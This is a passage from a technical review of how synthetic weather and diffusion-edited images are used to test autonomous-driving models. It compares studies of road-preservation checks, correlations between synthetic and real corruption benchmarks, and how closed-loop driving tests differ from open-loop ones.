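Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, concentrated on keeping the scene's contents. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text description. Baresi and colleagues used such models to change the scenery, season, weather or time of day in images from a driving simulator, and compared three methods:

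- **Instruction editing:** the model receives the image and an instruction such as "change season to autumn", and may redraw any part of the picture.
- **Inpainting:** the model repaints everything except the road, which the program copies from the original.
- **Inpainting with refinement:** after inpainting, a second model partly redraws the whole picture, guided by the edges in the original, so that the road blends in better.

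Copying the road is easy in a simulator, which supplies an exact map of the road's pixels. In a photograph, a person or another network would have to mark those pixels.

The program checks whether an edit has changed the road. A segmentation network marks the road in both the original and the edited image, and the program scores how well the two marked areas match, from 0 to 1. It discards any edited image that scores below 0.9. Baresi and colleagues chose this limit after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns.

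They then showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the program had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same. At least two-thirds of the viewers agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Program rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report that the program wrongly accepted only 3% of the images, or 3 of all 87. A more useful figure for testers is the share of accepted images that were wrongly accepted, which is 3 of 51, or about 6%. The program also rejected a quarter of the images in which people saw the same road. This mostly slows testing, since the generator can try again.

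In a separate survey, people rated the realism of individual images. Baresi and colleagues also let four driving models steer in the simulator under nine generated conditions and counted how often the car left its lane or hit something. For speed and consistency between frames, they generated the images for these drives with a network trained to copy the diffusion models.

| Method | Images the program rejected | Realism according to people | Driving failures |
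|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | About 48% | Lowest | 411 |
| Inpainting | Under 1% | Middle | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | Highest | 92 |

The models failed 600 times in total, compared with 31 times under the simulator's own weather and lighting. But more than two-thirds of the 600 failures came from instruction editing, the method that people found least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic images may have misled the models even though the road was intact. These images also differed more from the models' training data, so they may simply have been harder. To separate these explanations, a tester would need images that are equally unfamiliar to the model but differ in realism.

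In either case, a tester who chooses a method by the number of failures it finds will tend to choose the least realistic one. *DeepRoad*'s objection therefore applies to modern generators too, even if the tester checks the road.

Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because a slippery road can change the correct response. *DeepRoad* had assumed that the steering angle stays the same in snow and rain. Baresi and colleagues kept fog and dust storms, although a careful driver would slow down in both.

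They also tested the method in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, with a driving model that uses three cameras and a lidar. The model ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles under the generated conditions, and did neither without them. For these tests, the program also checked pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. The check compares which pixels belong to a traffic light, so it could miss a light that had changed from red to green. Someone would need to look at the images before blaming the model for all 25 red-light violations.

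### Invented and erased objects

Unlike a filter that brightens or blurs a photograph, a generator can add a pedestrian, because it redraws the picture from what it has learned about streets. In one of Ruck and colleagues' examples, Qwen added convincing fog to a street but also removed a black car and a white van, rather than hiding them in the fog.

A transformation that erases or adds objects can make the test count correct behavior as an error, which poorly rendered fog does not. If a van is erased but the label still lists it, the tester will count a model that correctly reports an empty road as having missed a vehicle. If a pedestrian is added but not labeled, a model that brakes for the pedestrian will appear to have braked for nothing.

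Ruck and colleagues sorted the judges' reasons for rejecting images. For imgaug, 97.5% of the reasons concerned only an unrealistic appearance. Most of the reasons for GPT-Image-1 (74.0%) and Qwen (66.7%) concerned only changes to the scene. These are percentages of rejections, and the judges rejected few Qwen images. Across all judgements, they objected to scene changes in about 11% of cases for GPT-Image-1 and 3.5% for Qwen. Among thousands of test images, even 3.5% could account for many of the driving model's apparent errors, particularly if the model rarely fails.

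A realistic video must also be consistent from one frame to the next. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes diffusion models whose images change drastically between frames. The editing system in *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make a rough video look more real. This step slightly lowered the scores for consistent 3D geometry, from 74.07 to 72.64, and for the position of lane markings, from 52.11 to 50.96.

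One remedy is to discard faulty images, as Baresi and colleagues do. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) describes a stricter version for edits that remove an object. A vision-language model checks that the object is gone, a second check compares the edges in the original and edited images, and the program keeps only edits that pass both.

Another remedy is to repair the image. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, blend each diffusion image with the simulator image it came from:

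blended pixel = w × diffusion pixel + (1 − w) × simulator pixel

The weight w depends on the kind of object. The diffusion model draws cyclists badly, for example, so cyclists get a low weight and come mostly from the simulator. With w = 0.2, a diffusion value of 200 and a simulator value of 100 give a blended value of 120. The program also matches the colours of the two pictures and smooths the weights to avoid visible seams.

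Shapiro and colleagues used blended images in training, with mixed results on real photographs from ACDC. Adding a combined set of artificial images raised a segmentation model's mIoU from 75.1% to 76.5%, while ordinary image filters alone raised it to 75.9%. The largest gain was in clear weather. At night, the filters did as well as the combined set, and in fog neither helped. For object detection, the best artificial training images came from a version that used no diffusion model. Blending can restore a missing cyclist, but these results do not show that the repaired images are better than simpler ones.

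### Provoking the same errors

A synthetic image can look almost identical to a real one and still not cause a model to make the same errors. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, explain this with four kinds of fidelity. A synthetic image can match a real image of the same scene in its pixels, in the features a network extracts from it, in the network's output, or in the safety consequences of that output.

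Two images with nearly identical pixels are guaranteed to produce the same output only if the remaining difference is too small to affect the network. Networks are often sensitive to small differences, as in adversarial examples, where a change too slight for a person to see alters the output. Cheng and colleagues use this sensitivity to give a precise meaning to the engineers' saying that "photo-realistic is not real".

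Conversely, some visible flaws are harmless. If a generator draws a blurry pedestrian 200 m from a slow car, safety doesn't depend on whether the model detects the pedestrian at that moment. The artificial image needs to lead to the same dangerous mistakes as the real one. Suppose that in real rain a model misses both a car close ahead and a distant one, but in artificial rain it misses only the distant one. The artificial image fails as a test, however good it looks, because it doesn't reveal that the model can miss the close car.

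Cheng and colleagues formally define a generated image as realistic for a given model if some real image of the described scene produces the same safety result. This definition is lenient, because a description such as "car ahead, rain" fits countless photographs, and a model may fail on one of them by chance. Realism in this sense also depends on the model being tested. When they adjusted an image generator so that a detector made the same safety-critical errors as on real photographs, the best settings were not always those that gave the closest match in other respects.

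It is also hard to check that an artificial image causes the same errors as a real one. The check requires real photographs of the condition, and testers alter images because such photographs are scarce. A simpler measure could replace this check if it predicted the model's behaviour. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested 13 measures, including the Fréchet inception distance, on simulator images that two GANs had made to look like photographs. They compared each measure with the errors, confidence and attention of a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping model.

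None of the existing measures matched the models' behaviour consistently across both tasks. The relationship became stronger when Lambertenghi and Stocco tuned measures based on scene contents to each task. One such measure, Baresi and colleagues' road check, compares only the part of a picture that a lane-keeping model needs and ignores most of what makes the picture look real.

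## Whether errors on altered images predict errors on real ones

An altered image can stand in for a real one if a driving model makes the same errors on both. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and their results seem to conflict. Part of the reason is that "the same errors" can mean three different things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a tester could do if it holds |
|---|---|---|
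| **Same ranking:** models that do better on altered images also do better on real ones | Many models, each scored on both kinds of image | Choose between models |
| **Same error level:** a model scores about the same on both | Scores from comparable scenes, for the model in question | Estimate how well the model will work in real fog |
| **Same faults:** a model fails on the same objects in both | Pairs of images that show one scene in real and in artificial weather | Find particular faults and fix them |

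Tests on altered images can rank models correctly even when they give the wrong error level. Suppose three models have an mIoU of 70%, 65% and 60% in real fog, and 50%, 40% and 30% in artificial fog. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, but the models score 20 to 30 points lower in artificial fog than in real fog.

A model can also have the same error rate on real and altered images but make different errors. Suppose it misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in real fog and 20 of the same 100 in artificial fog. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only about four pedestrians will be in both. An engineer who fixed only the misses found in artificial fog would leave most of the misses in real fog.

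### Ranking segmentation models

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested the ranking claim on street scenes. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored them on Cityscapes validation photographs altered with each of Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions, at severity level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then scored the same models on the real fog, rain, snow and night photographs in ACDC.

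They don't state how many models they used, but their list contains 26 combinations for Cityscapes, from U-Net (2015) to several versions of InternImage (2023). They ran some of these at two image sizes. The correlations were as follows:

| Altered images | Real images | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
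| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The last column is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between models on real images that a linear fit to their scores on altered images explains. Scores on artificial fog explain about 12% of the variation between models in real fog.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. The true correlation for fog could therefore be zero, but the gap between fog and snow is unlikely to be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because six of the models are different sizes of one design, SegFormer, and five are different sizes of another.

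The results for individual conditions don't support the conclusion Agnihotri and colleagues draw from the strong correlation for the mean, that "we do not need to go into the wild" to photograph such conditions. A team that used the fog corruption to choose a model for a foggy region, or the brightness corruption to choose one for night driving, would be choosing almost at random. Agnihotri and colleagues later warn that synthetic corruptions are "not universally reliable across all corruption types". Rain, one of ACDC's four conditions, also has no direct counterpart among the 15 corruptions.

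The results support a narrower conclusion, that models' average scores over many corruptions rank them fairly well by their average performance in bad weather. Ranking them by their lowest score on any single corruption was slightly more accurate. Two other measures of segmentation accuracy gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.86.

Even this conclusion depended on ACDC's real photographs. Checking artificial glare or dust the same way would also require real photographs of those conditions.

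### How much of the correlation is general model quality?

A good segmentation model usually beats a poor one on any set of street photographs, altered or not. The 26 models span eight years of progress, so we should expect some correlation between their scores on almost any two tests. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report the more important comparison, which is whether scores on the corrupted images predict real performance better than scores on unaltered photographs do.

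*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, covers 76 segmentation models and finds that those with higher scores on ordinary images also tend to do better under the corruption that hurts them most. Models built on transformers, a newer type of network, are much more robust to corruptions than models built on convolutions.

That difference could produce a strong correlation by itself. If the convolutional models score low on both tests and the transformers score high on both, the overall correlation will be high even if scores on corrupted images don't predict scores on real ones within either group. An engineer choosing between two transformers would then learn very little from the corruption test.

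Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to remove the effect of general quality. They first fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on a new set of images from its accuracy on the usual test set. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on usual images)

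For example, if models with 80% accuracy on the usual images typically reach 68% on the new ones, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

The study tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. No single artificial alteration consistently predicted robustness to all the natural changes, though brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most for new sets of photographs. Models trained on brightened or blurred images still gained little on those sets.

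This result measures only what is left after removing general quality, so it doesn't contradict the 0.759 for street scenes. Very little was left on ImageNetV2, because accuracy on the usual images predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. The new photographs also differ in how people collected them, not in the weather. But the method would suit the ACDC study well, and the data for it already exist.

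In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) help explain why an average over many corruptions predicts better than most single ones. They counted two corruptions as overlapping if training a network on one also helped it with the other, and used this to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, colour changes and spatial changes. They then assembled thousands of random test suites and compared 21 classifiers' loss of accuracy on each suite with their loss on five sets of real images, which included sketches, artworks and objects at odd angles.

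| Suite | Corruptions | Mean correlation with the real sets |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, three corruptions from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| Three categories, two from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| Six categories, one from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| Six categories, three from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich's list | 15 | 0.702 |

Among suites of six corruptions, the more varied ones predicted errors on real images better. Balance also helped. For suites of 12, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as little as 0.680 when some categories supplied many more corruptions than others. Laugros and colleagues' explanation is that a real change of setting alters many features of an image at once, so a varied suite covers more of them.

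On this account, a broad test suite mainly measures how well a model handles unfamiliar images in general. That is useful for comparing models, but a high average score is only weak evidence that a model handles fog well.

### A comparison that includes unaltered photographs

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2024) compared how models perform on artificial and real images, which the ACDC corruption study did not do. They scored 40 segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes on unaltered Cityscapes photographs, artificial images, and real images from ACDC and a set of Indian street photographs.

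To make their artificial images, they trained an add-on for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw a street scene that fits a given map of labels. They then gave it the Cityscapes label maps and added a word such as "snow" to the description. The road, cars and buildings stay where the label map puts them, but the generator redraws everything, so the results are not altered photographs in the strict sense. The method uses no bad-weather photographs from the test sets.

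| Real condition | Correlation with scores on unaltered Cityscapes | Correlation with scores on artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| Indian streets | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Scores on unaltered photographs explain 15% of the variation between models on real night images, and scores on artificial night images explain 72%. Adding the artificial images therefore explains at least 57 percentage points more than unaltered photographs alone, so general model quality cannot be the whole reason they predict performance at night. They also add a lot for snow and rain.

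For fog they add nothing measurable, because a model's ordinary Cityscapes score predicts its rank in real fog equally well. The standard fog corruption's correlation of 0.349 is lower than the ordinary score's. The two studies used different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that adding this corruption can make a ranking less accurate than using the unaltered photographs.

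More realistic fog gave higher correlations. Loiseau and colleagues also tested the depth-based fog developed by Sakaridis and colleagues, which reached 0.82, and images from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, which reached 0.89. With 40 models, the confidence interval for 0.82 is roughly 0.68 to 0.90, so the depth-based fog is probably much better than the standard corruption at ranking models, but it may be no better than unaltered photographs.

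About 500 artificial images were enough for a stable ranking. Loiseau and colleagues see the method as a first step that filters out weak prototypes and complements tests on real data. They can imagine generated images eventually replacing real ones in validation, but they don't claim that the images can do so yet.

### Convincing fog, unconvincing snow

In Ruck and colleagues' tests of appearance, fog was the easiest weather for simple programs to imitate, but the standard fog corruption hardly predicts how models rank in real fog. The standard snow corruption is a very good predictor of how they rank in real snow, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that its images look different from real snow to a human observer.

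One likely reason for the poor result in fog is that the standard corruption doesn't vary with distance and adds a cloudy texture. People tend to overlook these flaws, but a model that handles the texture badly would score low on the corruption for a reason that doesn't arise in real fog. The much higher correlation for depth-based fog fits this explanation.

Snow is harder to explain. The synthetic corruption leaves the road bare, while in real snow the road, pavement and verge may all be white. Both kinds of snow may destroy the fine textures that weaker models rely on, so that a model which uses shapes and context does well on both. If so, the corruption works as a general test of robustness rather than as an imitation of snow.

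The result for frost suggests the same thing. This corruption overlays a picture of frost on the photograph and doesn't look like fog, yet it predicted models' performance in real fog about twice as well as artificial fog did (0.680 against 0.349). Agnihotri and colleagues could test the idea by checking whether artificial snow also predicts performance in real rain and at night. If it does so equally well, its success has little to do with snow.

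Realism can still matter. Loiseau and colleagues also pasted generated objects, such as animals, into street scenes to test whether models detected them as out of place, and compared the results with those on real photographs of strange objects on roads. One measure was the share of ordinary pixels a model wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the strange ones. For one method of calculating a model's uncertainty, the correlation between synthetic and real results on this measure was 0.64 using all 23,040 altered images and 0.82 using the 656 that people had picked for their realism. For another method, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.81.

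The people who picked the images checked for faults such as colours that clashed with the scene or animals with only a head. A model can detect a pasted object by such faults, so removing them makes the test fairer.

### Error levels

A good ranking doesn't give a tester the right score. Loiseau and colleagues' results for snow show the difference. These are the mIoU scores, in percent, for four of their models:

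| Model | Unaltered Cityscapes | Artificial snow | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 46.5 | 61.7 |

The four models rank in the same order on artificial snow as on real snow, which is not true of their ranking on the unaltered photographs. But SETR does 15 points worse in artificial snow than in real snow, and MobileNet only 2 points worse. The gap between the best and worst model is 12 points in artificial snow and 25 in real snow. A tester could fit a line that converts artificial-snow scores into real-snow scores, but would need photographs of real snow to fit it.

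*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared error levels directly. The team drove about 700 km in Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024 and labelled 10,117 frames, most of them from snow, fog, strong light and other difficult conditions. They also used four published toolkits to add artificial versions of these conditions to clear-weather recordings from the same car.

Their camera test used SMOKE, a detector that estimates the position and size of vehicles in 3D from a single image. They trained it on clear-weather images only. The scores below are average precision for cars, from 0 to 100:

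| Condition | Real images | Artificial images, three toolkits | Closest artificial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 | 9% too low |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 to 31.5 | 26% too low |
| Blurred image | 15.0 | 23.3 to 29.6 | 55% too high |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 | 69% too high |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 | 187% too high |

The table leaves out the fourth toolkit, Robo3D, because the detector scored 38.78 with it in every condition. The detector also scored 38.78 with all four toolkits in a test that shifts only the lidar data. Robo3D therefore seems to have left the camera images unchanged, and 38.78 is probably the detector's score in clear weather.

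Artificial fog lowered that score by 8 to 16 points, while the score in real fog was 31 points below it. Wang and colleagues say they made the fog with imgaug, and the judges in Ruck and colleagues' comparison had accepted most of imgaug's fog images. A developer who relied on this fog would have thought the detector about three times as good in fog as it was.

The real and artificial images show different streets, so fog may not explain the whole gap. The real foggy scenes could contain more cars that are distant or partly hidden. To separate this effect from that of fog, a tester would need to know how the detector performs on those same streets in clear weather.

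Wang and colleagues then trained the same detector on real images from the difficult conditions. After this training, fog was the condition where artificial and real scores matched best. The detector scored 21.5 in real fog, and the closest artificial score was 20.0, about 7% lower. The artificial images had not changed, so how closely they reproduce real error levels depends on the model as well as the images.

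This closer match is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if the gap is within 30%. After the new training, the score on Robo3D's apparently unaltered images was 25.1, only 17% above the score in real fog, so those images would also count as a good simulation of fog. Once a detector performs well in a condition, almost any mild alteration will give about the right score.

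Similar scores are also uninformative when a detector finds almost nothing, because it will score about the same on most test sets. When Wang and colleagues trained the detector on artificial images, its score under strong light was 4.55 on real images and exactly 4.55 with three of the toolkits. An error level is informative only when the condition clearly affects the model without making it fail almost completely.

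### Similar features and better training

Some evidence cited in favour of altered images does not directly support any of the three claims. Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024), in *A-BDD*, made 35 altered versions of 1,820 photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. The versions cover seven effects, including dense fog, rain streaks, puddles and sun glare, each at five strengths. Several effects use estimated depth.

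They propose that a safety argument for synthetic images should rest on three kinds of evidence: the images look right to people, they are similar to real images by an algorithmic measure, and training on them improves performance in the real condition. They tested the last two.

One test of how closely synthetic fog resembles real fog used a network trained to recognise fog, rain, snow and sun in 4,310 photographs from the internet. The network classified 99% of the images in the best depth-based fog set as fog, but no more than 43% in any comparison set made with Albumentations. This shows that depth-based fog has features the network uses to recognise fog.

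However, the same network recognised only 68% of the real fog images in ACDC, so it recognised artificial fog more reliably than real fog. It also classified more than 91% of the strongest artificial rain images as fog. A weather classifier can confirm that an effect is visible, but not that its strength is realistic or that it harms a driving model's performance as real weather would.

To test the value for training, they took a segmentation model that had learned from BDD100K and trained it further on each altered set in turn. Its mIoU on ACDC's real rain started at 50.7%:

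| Further training | mIoU on real rain |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7% |
| Rain streaks, strength 2 | 52.1% |
| Albumentations fog, best setting | 51.3% |
| Dense fog, strength 5 | 49.3% |
| Combined rain effects, strength 5 | 48.4% |

The best gain was 1.4 points, and the strongest effects made the model worse. The 1.4-point figure is probably too high, because Assion and colleagues trained for 30 rounds and kept the round that scored best on the same rain photographs they used for the final score.

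Among the 35 sets, training worked better with those statistically closer to real rain. Their Fréchet inception distance to ACDC's rain had a correlation of −0.77 with the final mIoU. But this pattern did not hold outside those sets. The best Albumentations fog set had a distance of 235, nearly twice that of the best rain streaks (126), and still helped more than most of the 35.

A set of images can be useful for training without being a good test. In Loiseau and colleagues' experiment with strange objects, picking the most realistic images made the test more accurate but had no clear effect on training. A test could also reveal real faults even if training on the same images does not fix them, as when training on Clear2Fog's images failed to improve detection in real fog. Assion and colleagues' list lacks the item most relevant to a safety argument about testing, a comparison of one fixed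 model's errors on artificial and real images.

### Finding the same faults

DeepTest was built to find individual images on which a model steers wrongly, so its value depends mostly on the claim about faults, which has the least evidence. The studies above compare averages over hundreds of images, and an average doesn't show which objects the model missed.

Some evidence suggests that a model can make different errors on altered and real images even when its average scores are similar. Tijink and colleagues' detector scored about the same overall in heavy artificial rain as in real rain, but in artificial rain it did worse on small objects and better on large ones. If it misses different types of object, it must also miss different individual objects.

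A direct test would measure the share of faults in artificial weather that recur in real weather, because engineers would waste effort fixing the rest. It would also measure the share of real-weather faults that the artificial weather reveals, to show how much the test misses. In the example of 20 missed pedestrians in each kind of fog, an overlap of four makes both shares 20%, the same as chance. An overlap of 15 would make both 75%.

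ACDC's pairs are a possible starting point. A tester could add artificial fog to the clear photograph in a pair and compare the model's errors with those on the real foggy photograph. The traffic differs between the two, so the comparison would have to focus on fixed objects such as kerbs, poles and signs. The clear photographs also have no labels, so someone would have to draw them or adapt the labels from the foggy photographs.

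Such a test also needs a baseline, because a model can make different errors on two real photographs of the same foggy street taken a minute apart. If 60% of its errors recur between the two real photographs, a 55% overlap between artificial and real fog would be excellent, though it could look like a failure without the baseline.

Until someone runs such tests, an error on an altered image is best treated as a reason to look for the same error in real data. If a model fails to detect a cyclist in artificial fog, an engineer can search the company's recordings for cyclists in real fog and check whether the model misses them too.

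### How Waymo validates its cars for snow

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, doesn't rely on images alone. In Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), a blog post from October of that year, the company describes how it was preparing its cars for winter. It lists three methods of validation:

- **Real driving:** its cars had covered tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places such as Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra.
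- **Closed courses:** test sites let it create extreme situations on purpose, such as a loss of grip on ice.
- **Simulation:** this lets testing continue after the snow has melted and covers rare events, such as the heavy snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025.

The post does not mention altered photographs, though Waymo may still use them, since a short public article need not describe every internal test. But much of what the post describes cannot be tested by adding a snow effect to a camera image, including how the cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, clean and heat their sensors, and slow down when the tyres lose grip.

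Waymo uses simulation to supplement its real driving in snow. Loiseau and colleagues propose a similar role for generated images, though Waymo's simulation is on a much larger scale. Waymo gives no figures for how closely its simulated results match its cars' behavior in real snow.

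## From a wrong prediction to a driving failure

In an open-loop test, the recorded car follows the path a human drove, even if the model would have steered it off the road. In a closed-loop test, such as one run in NVIDIA's simulator, the model's steering determines the next image. An alteration that seems harmless in one kind of test can cause many failures in the other.

### When errors cancel and when they build up

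Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, its axles are 2.8 m apart, and its model processes 20 images per second. On one image, the model turns the front wheels 1 degree too far to the left. By the time the next image arrives, the car has turned by about 0.27 degrees and moved 2 mm sideways. If the model handles the next image correctly, it steers slightly to the right and passengers don't notice.

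If the model instead makes the same 1-degree error on every image and never corrects it, a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane crosses the lane line after about 1.1 seconds. The MSE is the same if the error alternates between left and right from one image to the next, although the car then drives almost straight. Both errors are well within DeepTest's tolerance.

Feedback often limits the build-up. If a model steers back by 1 degree for every half metre the car is off-centre, a constant error of 1 degree leaves the car half a metre to one side, where the correction cancels the error. This only works while the model can still locate the lane. If the alteration hides the lane lines, or the car drifts into a position that the training images did not cover, the errors can grow.

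The same reasoning applies to missed objects. At 15 metres per second, a car whose model misses a pedestrian in one image has 0.75 m less room to stop. If the model misses the pedestrian for two seconds, the car has 30 m less.

Closed-loop tests also avoid the question of whether the human driver's steering angle still fits the altered image. The tester only has to check whether the car stayed on the road.

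### One set of alterations, three tests

Lambertenghi and colleagues used the same image transformations in open-loop and closed-loop tests. They excluded shear, rotation and reflection from their catalogue of 38 transformations because these can distort a scene so much that even a human could not choose a valid driving command. Small rotations could have stayed in, since they match a tilted camera. They also excluded both kinds of generative edit, because one requires input images like those its network was trained on and the other exaggerates textures and colours. They dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image, and a simulator running at 30 images per second leaves only 33.3 milliseconds for each.

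They ran the remaining 32 transformations at five strengths. The open-loop test used SegFormer, a segmentation model, on computer-generated street scenes. The closed-loop tests used a version of DAVE-2 that controls speed as well as steering, trained separately in two simulators. The Udacity simulator models wheel friction, while the Donkey Car simulator represents a 1:16 scale radio-controlled car and uses a simpler rule to move it. They ran each transformation 50 times in each simulator, once at each strength on each of ten roads. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

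| Alteration | Segmentation, mean IoU | Successful runs, Udacity | Successful runs, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Shift | not tested | 20% | 64% |

Snow hardly affected segmentation, but it made the car leave its lane in 35 of 50 runs in Udacity and only 2 of 50 in Donkey Car. Changing the contrast left the segmentation IoU unchanged but caused far more failures in Donkey Car than in Udacity. Impulse noise had one of the worst effects on segmentation and almost none on driving. If the program scattered the noisy pixels afresh in each frame, the steering errors may have largely cancelled each other out.

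The full results show the same lack of agreement. Across the 31 alterations that all three tests share (counting increased and reduced saturation separately), the correlation between IoU and driving success is about 0.1 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car. Even between the two simulators, driving success is only weakly correlated, at 0.3.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of closing the loop, because the segmentation model and the driving models are different networks with different tasks. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the differences between simulators to how the cars move, but the images and the trained copy of DAVE-2 also differed between simulators. A cleaner experiment would score one model's steering on recorded images and then let the same model drive.

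A success rate can also hide bad driving. With Poisson noise, which imitates the randomness of arriving light, every run in Udacity counted as a success, but the car finished in an average of 50 seconds, against 97 seconds without the noise. It was driving almost twice as fast on the same roads. With Gaussian noise, 86% of the runs succeeded, but in those runs a measure of weaving, based on how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

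Some failures were unrelated to steering. In Donkey Car, increased saturation caused 27 failures, all because the car ran out of time. A test that compared only steering angles could not have detected them.

### Retraining for simulated weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. The existing model drove on new, randomly generated roads while a program altered its images. A conventional controller, which had access to the exact route, calculated the correct steering and speed at each moment. The model then trained on these answers. On a separate set of test roads, more runs succeeded in every kind of weather:

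| Simulated weather | Success before retraining | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |

There were few runs. The failure counts imply that the car completed two roads in fog before retraining and eight afterwards. After retraining, it failed on three roads in each of clear weather, rain and snow, which suggests that the shape of those roads had become a bigger problem than the weather.

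Retraining also exposed the model to new roads, which probably explains some of the improvement, since the model did better in clear weather too. To measure the benefit of the altered images alone, the researchers would have needed a second model retrained on the same new roads without alterations. The retrained model also weaved more in clear weather, where the measure of weaving rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

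The experiment shows that training on simple image alterations can help a model cope with a simulator's fog and rain, which is useful because the alterations look different from the simulated weather. But all of the weather was simulated, so the experiment does not show that the model would cope with real fog, and Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may not carry over to real roads.

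### Flicker between frames

Many programs alter each image independently. This is realistic for sensor noise, because the random part of the noise changes with every exposure. But dirt stays on the lens, and a raindrop may hide the same part of the view for several seconds. If a program draws new drops for every frame, they flicker.

Flicker can make a test too easy. If drops cover a distant cyclist in 5% of frames and their positions are independent from frame to frame, the chance that they cover the cyclist in any given three consecutive frames is only about 1 in 8,000. A real drop that hides the cyclist for two seconds hides it for 40 consecutive frames at 20 frames per second. Flicker can also make steering errors partly cancel out. In the earlier example, an error of 1 degree to the left on every image turns the car by 5.4 degrees in a second if nothing corrects it. If each error is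 randomly to the left or right, the car typically turns by only 1.2 degrees in total.

Flicker can instead make the test too hard for a model that compares frames, as it may have done for Autumn in DeepRoad's tests. Repeating the same overlay in every frame avoids flicker and suits a smear on the lens, but it would leave snowflakes hanging motionless in front of the car. Aher makes a related criticism of standard corruption benchmarks, which mostly alter pictures from the web and so do not reproduce how a car's view changes over time.

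The moving effects in PerturbationDrive, the testing tool that grew out of the 2025 study, avoid both problems. Leonhard and colleagues produce them in two ways:

- **Video overlays:** someone films rain, snow, smoke, birds or glare against a green background. The program makes the green transparent and keeps the film in step with the simulator's frames. The five strengths range from 20% to 100% opacity.
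- **Drops and flakes on the lens:** the program gives each one a position, size and speed, and updates them at every frame. Drops slide down the picture and may merge, while flakes fall more slowly and drift farther sideways.

Filmed rain is still a flat layer, though, so it does not change with the car's speed and leaves the road dry.

For its targeted alterations, the tool maps the pixels that most influence the model's prediction, then blurs, darkens or covers only that area. It can also start simulated raindrops there. This is a good way to find weak points, but it gives little indication of how often rain would cause a failure, because where real drops land doesn't depend on which pixels influence the model.

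PerturbationDrive works on recorded images or in a running simulator, where it intercepts each camera frame before the model receives it. It supports CARLA and the two earlier simulators. In its simplest closed-loop mode, it starts each effect at low strength and increases the strength until the car fails. It can also search for difficult combinations of road shape, effect and strength.

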